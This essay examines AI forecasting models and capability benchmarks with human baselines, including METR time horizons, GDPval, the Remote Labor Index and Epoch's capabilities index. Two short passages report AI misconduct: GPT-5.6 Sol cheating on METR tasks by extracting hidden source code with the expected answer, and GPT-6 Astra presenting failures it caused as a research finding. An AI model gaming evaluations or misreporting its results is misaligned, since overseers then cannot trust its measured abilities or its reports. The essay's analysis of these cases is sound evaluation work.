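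The length of takeoff is very sensitive to how quickly taste improves with effective compute. It also depends heavily on the human spread, on AI's taste when it first automates coding, and on how much research would slow down with a tenth of the compute for experiments. Its start date depends on other inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model because one of these inputs, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative is simpler because it treats coding and taste as a single skill, but as a result it can't forecast what happens after AI matches the best researchers.

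The model's forecasts in 2026 shifted to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* then moved the forecasts slightly earlier still.

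The April revision was almost entirely about coding. Time horizons had been doubling faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require. He made only minor changes to his assumptions about takeoff, so the earlier dates are not evidence that AI's research taste was improving faster than the model assumed.

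Subtracting one median date from another is also the wrong way to estimate the length of takeoff. Before the April revision, Lifland's medians for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. The wait for automated coding and the wait from then until AI matches top experts could both be very long, and when two such uncertain waits are added, the median of the total is longer than the sum of their medians.

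### Does the human scale continue past the best person?

The model's definition of a superintelligent researcher is based on how an AI would rank among an unlimited number of people drawn from the process that produced the company's researchers. In a normal distribution, someone 9.3 SDs above the median occurs about once in 10^20 people, roughly a billion times the number who have ever lived. If the human maximum is 7 to 9 SDs above the median, as Greenblatt suspects, no sample would contain anyone that good, and an AI could rank above everyone in it without the ranking showing how far above. The definition would then work only if the forecaster extended the normal distribution beyond the human maximum.

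Even if the curve continues, output might not keep rising with it. One reader of the model asked whether a researcher 9 SDs above the median would really have ideas 50 times as good. Lifland answered that the model caps taste, so gains shrink as AI approaches the cap, and that a constant factor per SD is a good approximation around the human range. His small survey of researchers supports that approximation. But the level at which the cap begins to matter is a guess, and superintelligence lies well outside the range the survey covers.

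Extra ability could also raise output more beyond the human range than within it. The first AI to surpass everyone might quickly find ideas that no earlier researcher could have reached, whereas an excellent researcher competes with others for the same ideas. If so, going from the tenth-best researcher to the best should already raise output by more than the usual factor per SD. Lifland's survey shows no sign of this, since the gain per SD was about the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. But 12 answers are too few to rule out a larger gain at the very top.

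### Averaging the researchers

The model calculates a company's overall taste by replacing every researcher whom AI surpasses and averaging the taste of everyone who remains. In a company of 1,000, the three best researchers would supply only about 1% of the total. In practice, they may choose the research direction for hundreds of colleagues, which would give them far more influence.

This probably makes the model overestimate what a company gains when AI first matches its best researcher. With simple averaging, an ordinary company's taste is about 1.1, so raising everyone to 3.7 improves it 3.4-fold. For research as a whole, Kokotajlo and Lifland earlier assumed that a real company is already halfway, in ratio terms, between an all-median and an all-best one. Under the same assumption, the company's taste would start at 1.9 and improve only 1.9-fold.

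Lifland accepts the criticism. He says the team meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time, and that a faithful version would have to track how much computing power each person and each AI controls. The model also ignores the possibility that people and AI have different strengths and choose better experiments together than either would alone.

### From test scores to taste

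The rate of improvement rests on the assumption that AI's taste will cross the human range about as fast as its other skills have. Testers can score most of those other skills, and developers can train AI on scored tasks far more easily than on choosing a research direction. If taste lags for that reason, the model's M is too high. In the test by Baig and colleagues, even the best model was well behind researchers at judging safety proposals. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* reached the conclusion in its title after trying to test whether models can predict which approaches will pay off before anyone carries them out. But both results concern the level of AI's taste at one time, and a low level is compatible with fast improvement.

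Taste may also depend on practice. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running partly by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and some of that knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. In the model, AI's taste depends only on effective compute. If practice matters too, AI's taste would improve faster than the model predicts at a company that runs more experiments, and might improve more slowly at one short of compute.

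The Project claims little certainty here. Kokotajlo considers its model the best existing one of AI research automation but trusts it less for takeoff than for dates. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more for now than better estimates of the inputs. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the speed at which AI's taste improves is the most important input to a fast takeoff, and that nobody has studied it publicly.

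Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal has since provided a more direct measurement. Its efficiency measure is close to the AI Futures Model's definition of taste as value per unit of computing. Before December 2025, efficiency doubled every 14 months. If effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, that gives an M of about 0.22, which is slightly below the model's median and too low for taste alone to accelerate progress.

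The three-month doubling time since then would put M at about 1, far above the 0.32 needed. That estimate is probably too high, because effective compute may have grown faster in 2026 and the efficiency measure exaggerates small gains in quality near human level. Final scores on TasteVal, which avoid that exaggeration, show no such acceleration and still imply an M of only about 0.2.

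## Rating tasks by the time or money they cost a human

The AI Futures Model's coding forecasts are based on time horizons, which rate tasks by how long they take a human programmer. A task that takes a programmer an hour is one hour long, and AI progress is measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete. Other tests rate tasks by what an employer or client pays a person to do them. Neither approach requires ranking people by skill, but the ratings still depend on which people's times and prices are used.

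### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's version of the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. People need a few seconds for the shortest tasks, such as recognising which of four file names belongs to a shell script, and up to 30 hours for the longest. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

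METR first has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR converts each result into a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length:

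P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose an AI makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths. The last column gives the curve that fits its results best.

| Task length for people | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
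|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 (95%) | 93% |
| 16 minutes | 15 (75%) | 79% |
| 64 minutes | 11 (55%) | 53% |
| 256 minutes | 5 (25%) | 25% |

This curve crosses 50% at 73 minutes, which is the AI's 50% time horizon. The curve's β is about 0.61, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The curve crosses 80% at 15 minutes, so the AI's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

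The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the AI's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

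### Doubling times and the newest models

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days over that period, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would make every model's horizon too long but would hardly change the trend.

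In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table compares the doubling times from the two suites.

| Models included | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the larger suite since 2019 uses the original results for the oldest models, which METR did not retest. Results on both suites indicate that progress has sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on the tasks. On the larger suite, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

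Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Marcus puts at 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR warned at the same time that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

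The warning reflects how few tasks the best models still fail. Without failures at the upper end, the data cannot show where the curve falls to 50%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Cotra, also at METR, makes the same complaint about precision in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she forecast that the best model's horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, and by March she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

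Cheating has made the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

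These problems matter for extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, or about ten months at one doubling every 89 days, which would bring the date forward to early 2027. METR could not confirm a 167-hour horizon with its current suite, because the longest tasks in it take people about 30 hours.

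### The price of longer tasks

METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. A task's length should be estimated from several successful attempts, and people often fail. If half of the attempts succeeded, getting three successes would take about six attempts and cost about $48,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt such a task.

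METR has therefore relied more on estimates as tasks get longer. In the larger suite, it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the other 26. If those estimates are twice as long as people would need, a model that succeeds at half the long tasks will seem to have twice its true horizon. The newest models' horizons depend most on these long tasks, for which the human data is weakest.

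### Whose hours?

METR mostly times contractors with about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know the field but have never seen the project. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own code that its regular maintainers had already solved. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

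At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employer considering AI with that horizon as a replacement for experienced staff should expect it to handle only tasks that those staff finish in much less than two hours.

Newcomers spend much of their extra time learning the project, though, so it would be wrong to divide every horizon by 5 or 18. If that learning takes three hours, a fix that takes a maintainer 15 minutes would take a contractor 13 times as long, but a 40-hour job would take only 43 hours. Larger jobs require more background knowledge, but the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time should still shrink as jobs get longer.

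The choice of people can also change the trend. In the same example, if AI's horizon doubles from four to eight contractor hours, it grows fivefold in maintainer hours, from one to five. Kwa and colleagues saw something similar on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, which has time estimates for engineers who already know the code. Horizons on that test doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's tasks. They suspect that the estimates are too short for the easiest bugs, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and later growth look too fast.

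Timing only successful people introduces an error in the other direction. If two of ten people finish a task in two hours and the other eight give up after a whole day, METR's original method rates it as a two-hour task. Such a task is much harder than one that everybody finishes in two hours, so a model that fails at it gets a shorter horizon than it should. METR's later analysis, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, corrects for this where it has human success rates. On OSWorld, where people succeeded 72.4% of the time, it divides each task's time by 0.724, which increases the time by 38%. For a question that only a tenth of people answer correctly, the correction multiplies the time by ten. METR did not apply the correction to its own tasks because many of the human failures there had causes that don't affect AI.

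In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more generally that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its peers. He is right that a few people's times can determine a task's rating, but the suite has hundreds of timed attempts. An error that doubled every task's estimated time would double every horizon. With a doubling time of 207 days, even a tenfold error of this kind would move a forecast date by less than two years. An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious, because it changes the doubling time.

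### What a horizon says about human level

A two-hour time horizon means that an AI succeeds at about half of the tasks that took successful contractors two hours. It doesn't give the AI's percentile among workers. To say that the AI is better than 70% of programmers, METR would need to know how often different programmers succeed at the same tasks, and how well. The trend line therefore can't show when AI passes the median programmer or the best one.

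People succeeded in 286 (51%) of their 558 attempts at METR's tasks of a minute or longer, so a model at its 50% horizon may be doing about as well as the people who were timed. The comparison is rough because some human failures had causes that don't affect AI, and the human attempts covered tasks of many lengths.

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard for software that somebody has to rely on. METR's 80% horizons partly meet this objection, but they are much shorter, about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR has not measured 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate. Even if they do, a company that needs 99% reliability will have to wait longer than one that can accept 50%.

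A different problem arises at the upper end of the scale, where, as Kwa and colleagues remark, a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon. One might reason that if an AI does better than people on tasks of every length, no length marks the limit of its ability. The AI Futures Project has used this idea to argue that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a quantity that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite. The argument matters because the input for faster-than-exponential growth is the one that can move the Project's date for automated coding by two decades.

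Under METR's definition, however, an AI can be better than people at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon. Suppose people succeed at 30% of projects that take a year and an AI succeeds at 40%. The AI is better, but its success rate is below 50%, so its horizon is less than a year. Its horizon would be infinite only if its success rate stayed above 50% for tasks of any length.

One could instead define the horizon as the longest task on which AI does at least as well as people. It would then become infinite as soon as AI was ahead at every length, but METR's published trend does not measure this, and doing so would require human success rates on very long projects. Also, if an AI does equally well on short and long tasks, β is close to zero and the fitted horizon means little. METR therefore leaves out tests on which most models have a β below 0.25. If AI surpassed people,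 the measure might stop working without a burst of ever faster doublings beforehand.

### Other kinds of work

METR's analysis of other fields used nine existing tests and data about Tesla's self-driving software. In early 2025, AI had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tests of using a computer through its screen, but were growing about as fast. Self-driving improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

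In some fields, task length doesn't predict difficulty well enough for a time horizon to be meaningful. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a person can skip through a long video to find the answer, so the video's length isn't a good measure of how long the task takes a human.

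All of these tests have answers that are easy to check. METR's own tasks also rarely involve other people or scarce resources, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" like these. They found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though it was improving about as quickly on them as on the cleaner ones.

Records from inside AI companies give a better idea of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting METR's curve to each pair gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. Each fit uses only two points, but the results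 are far below the 12 to 16 hours that METR measured for the best models in the spring. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to argue that the benchmark trend badly exaggerates what AI can do. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the gap has been widening.

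Part of this gap comes from comparing different people. If the companies estimated how long tasks would take their own researchers, who know the projects well, METR's contractors might have needed 5 to 18 times as long for the same work. That could explain most, but probably not all, of a 33-fold gap, and messier tasks may account for much of the rest. Naam extrapolated his benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability, because nobody has reliable direct measurements for the newest models. His criticism is therefore strongest against forecasters who treat a benchmark hour as an hour of an employee's time.

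### Comparing costs in dollars

Measuring tasks in human hours leaves out what the AI costs to run. METR has proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a recent record. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, with gains of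 about 1% and 1.5%.

The cost of the human work is uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each step. But the measure counts partial improvements and includes the cost of failed ideas, which took most of the contributors' time. This makes it better suited to measuring research than a test with a pass mark.

### Wages and fees as weights

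Prices can also determine how much each task counts. Suppose eight of a freelancer's ten jobs pay $10 each and the other two pay $200 each. An AI that can do only the eight small jobs completes 80% of the tasks but earns 17% of the fees. A score weighted by fees measures the share of paid work, by value, that AI can take over. For employees, the equivalent weight is the time a task takes multiplied by the hourly wage.

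A high fee doesn't mean a task is hard for AI. Fees, like pay, depend on much besides the skill involved. SWE-Lancer is a test made from about 1,400 freelance software jobs, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price and o1's success at it, and concluded that a "task value horizon", the price at which AI succeeds half the time, would probably be meaningless on this test.

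Weights based on prices also go out of date. If AI learns to do a $200 translation for $2, the task's market value falls by 99% although customers get the same translation. Updating the weights would then give AI almost no credit for a task it has mastered, but keeping them would mean rating tasks by prices that people no longer pay.

### GDPval

GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). OpenAI chose occupations that consist mainly of knowledge work and have large total wages, such as law, nursing, engineering and financial analysis. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan, and supplied the files a person would need. The tasks take an expert about seven hours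 on average.

Other professionals from the same occupation then judge whether the AI's work is better than, worse than or as good as a human expert's, without knowing which is which. GDPval has a clearer reference group than METR's tasks because it compares the AI's work directly with that of experienced members of the occupation. However, the wages affect only the choice of occupations. Each occupation has about 30 tasks, so one with ten times the total wages of another does not count for more.

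At the test's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* described GPT-5.2 as having reached parity with industry experts and Claude Opus 4.6 as probably better still. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the November 2026 launch of GPT-6.2 Astra included a graph for what seems to be an internal second version of the test.

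These percentages count ties in the AI's favour, so a score of 50% is not quite parity. An AI that wins 35 comparisons in 100 and ties 15 scores 50%, but the human expert wins the other 50. At a score of 70.9%, the expert still wins 29.1% of comparisons. The score also doesn't measure how bad the AI's failures are. A lawyer could stay employed if one brief in four were slightly weaker than a colleague's, but not if one in four cited an invented precedent.

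*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very unevenly spread and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Its test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking where the newest models are most valuable, but it can't show how much of the economy AI could take over, since it omits the fields where AI is least useful.

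### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a harsher test of paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000 in total, or about 25 hours and $600 each. The AI gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Evaluators then compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

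The best agent at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%, according to a reader's comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). The comment also reports that the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of failures and incomplete or in an unusable form in another 35.7%. The best agent would have earned less than $2,000, a little over 1% of the possible fees. That is about half its share of projects, so the projects it could do paid less than average.

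Models of the same generation nearly matched experts on GDPval but failed almost everything on the Remote Labor Index, which launched within about a month of each other. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take people more than three times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and many involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. An AI also gets credit on GDPval whenever a judge likes its work at least as much as one expert's, but on the Remote Labor Index only when the whole project is good enough to sell. The launch scores are more than a year old, and current models would probably do considerably better, but the gap between the scores shows how much the result can depend on the choice of paid work.

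### Why parity has not meant replacement

When GPT-5.2 reached parity on GDPval, Epoch AI noted that AI's economic effects were still muted. It attributed this to the need to run most benchmarks quickly and repeatedly, which leads testers to choose clean tasks with a definite end. A GDPval task comes with its instructions and files, whereas an employee often has to find out what needs doing, get the information from colleagues and change course when the goal changes.

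Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested this on three parts of his own job. He asked AI to rebuild the interactive website for a complicated economic model, to write an article from supplied data, and to move a finished article from Google Docs to the organisation's website and newsletter. The website worked but gave wrong results. The article written by AI still had so many small errors after two rounds of comments that he would have preferred to start again. When moving the finished article, one agent struggled to copy and paste the text, and another copied it but made up the footnotes.

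The third task usually takes Ho about two hours, well within the five-hour horizon that METR had measured for the best model then available. But it requires working through a screen, where horizons are up to 100 times shorter, so a five-hour horizon could fall to three minutes. A general time horizon or an average score across occupations would not have shown that this task, the most tedious part of his job, was among the hardest for AI. He estimated a 10% chance that AI would do it unaided by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

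In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported on AI models' work on a larger set of Epoch AI's regular tasks, which they graded by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. For instance, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

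An AI that scores 65% on a task may save less than 65% of the labour, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and somebody has to find and correct its mistakes. If a task takes a person ten hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes seven, the saving is 30%. If checking and repairing takes eleven hours, using the AI makes the work slower. Savings can therefore stay small while scores rise, then jump when the AI's work becomes good enough to use without correction.

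Epoch AI now partly automates making basic charts, and Hong and colleagues removed this task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff still have the rest of their jobs to do. Ho expects the same pattern elsewhere. If AI learned to write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, he suggests, the interviewer's job would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions. A test based on the old job would give too little weight to these tasks, which matter more once the preparation is automated.

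## Placing groups of people on a common benchmark scale

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines many of them into a single scale that covers a wider range of ability. The scale can also compare models that have no test in common. Groups of people can go on the same scale if they have taken some of the tests.

### Joining tests into one scale

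The method gives each AI model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve then predicts the model's score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

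Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and only model Y takes both.

| Model | Score on easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on hard benchmark (difficulty 2) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not tested | 0.5 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Z | Not tested | 27% | 1.5 |

On this curve, Y's 88% puts it one unit above the easy benchmark and its 12% one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. X is half a unit above the easy benchmark and Z half a unit below the hard one. Z is therefore one unit more capable than X, although its only score is much lower than X's.

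Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities. They used 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and looked for the values that best reproduced those scores. The formula uses only differences, so the zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

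Very hard benchmarks are difficult to place on the scale because, when every model scores close to zero, a benchmark slightly too hard for the best model looks much like one that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on 41 benchmarks. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score is now 173, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. The model Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 153 points when it came out in November 2025 and now ranks 55th of 240 models. Epoch AI calculates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

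### Adding people as if they were models

Epoch AI launched the index without a human baseline or a score that corresponded to artificial general intelligence, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab supplied human baselines by treating each group of people as another AI model in the data. It took the groups' scores from published studies and fitted the same curve.

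| Group | Capability | Number of human scores | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | Almost level in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | Forecast for October 2027 |

Skilled generalists are educated people working outside their specialty, such as PhD students answering questions from another science. The domain expert is 1.99 units above the average human, a gap AI took roughly two and a half years to cross. The top performer is another 1.99 units above the domain expert.

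The Policy Lab forecast when AI would match the top performer by linearly extrapolating the trend of the three best models at each date. The forecast's 95% interval, May 2027 to March 2028, is narrow for a target that depends on two human scores.

One of those scores is the olympiad gold medallist's 90% on MATH, which AI had already passed in 2024. The other is the top player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. GeoBench is therefore probably the main reason the top performer is so far above GPT-5. A forecast apparently about the most able people in science and technology may depend largely on one person's GeoBench score.

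When a group's score is near the maximum, small errors in it also change the group's position a lot. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, increasing a score from 90% to 95% raises the implied capability by 0.75 units, which is more than a year of progress at 0.55 units a year.

The scores for the committee of experts have an even odder basis. One is the human teams' combined score of 35% on FrontierMath. The other, 79.6% on a benchmark of financial work, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, so no committee achieved it.

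### Comparing the forecast with later models

The Policy Lab's data ended with GPT-5, but its human groups can be roughly converted into points on Epoch AI's index. The Policy Lab placed Claude 3 Opus just above 1.54 and GPT-5 at 2.81, a little higher than in the original fit. Epoch AI gives the two models 126.5 and 150 points, so one unit on the Policy Lab's scale equals about 18.5 points. That puts the domain expert at about 145, the committee at 153 and the top performer at 182.

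By this conversion, AI matched the committee in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153. The current record of 173 is about two-thirds of the way from the committee to the top performer. At 14 points a year, the remaining nine points would take about eight months, so AI would match the top performer in the summer of 2027. That date is slightly earlier than the Policy Lab's central date but within its interval.

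The forecast has so far been accurate about how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. Its predictions about people have not been tested comparably, because nobody has measured more top performers since. Adding a few better human scores could move the target by more than AI scores have risen in the past year.

### When ordinary people outrank experts

The order of the groups looks sensible partly because the Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones. With all 38, the average human ranked above the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

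This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Most of the average human's scores came from tests of common sense, which are easy for people and have historically been hard for AI. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult scientific tests, such as GPQA Diamond.

The method estimates a test's difficulty mainly from AI models' scores, so it rates a test as hard if most models do badly on it. If such a test has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, ordinary people who score 84% on it have an implied capability of 3.3, higher than GPT-5's. The method does not account for the test being easy for people, because it assumes that every test-taker finds the same tests hard.

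The Policy Lab filled some gaps with guesses about how each group would have scored. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still came out higher than seemed plausible. Real scores for ordinary people on the hardest tests would help, though people and AI would still find different things difficult.

Removing the eight benchmarks avoids the problem but leaves out many of the tasks on which people compare best with AI, so the crossing dates apply only to the technical and scientific tests that remain. One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, so AI has clearly not passed them in general. The Policy Lab replied that it claimed only that AI matched or exceeded these groups' accuracy on this kind of closed-ended test.

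### Four skills instead of one

In August 2026 the Policy Lab replaced the single capability with four. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), every person or model has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and every benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each. With g for the score expected from guessing and d for difficulty, the predicted score is:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

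In this sum, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The Policy Lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that had been left out of the fit.

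| Ability | Position of the best AI in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Above the average human, near the skilled generalist | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Near the skilled generalist | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | Below people | None, because nobody had tested the newest models |

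The date when AI passes a human group can therefore differ by years depending on which skill is measured. On the single scale, AI passed domain experts in 2025. On the science scale, every model since 2023 has scored above every human group. The Policy Lab suspects that the science tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. On one chemistry test, for example, people with chemistry PhDs scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%.

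The four-part version needs far more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The Policy Lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists, and generalists at least as good as average people, on every skill. This requirement guarantees a sensible order of the human groups, so that order is no longer evidence that the method works.

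Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four runs, AI was still below the average human in fluid intelligence but about to pass every human group in agentic capabilities. The Policy Lab's headline dates come from the other six runs, although both sets of runs fit the data equally well.

The groups also changed between versions. The olympiad medallist was classed as a top performer in the first analysis and as a domain expert in the second. The estimated 89.8% on MMLU first represented domain experts, then the best high-school students. With so few scores per group, these choices can noticeably change the result.

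### Can one line rank people and machines?

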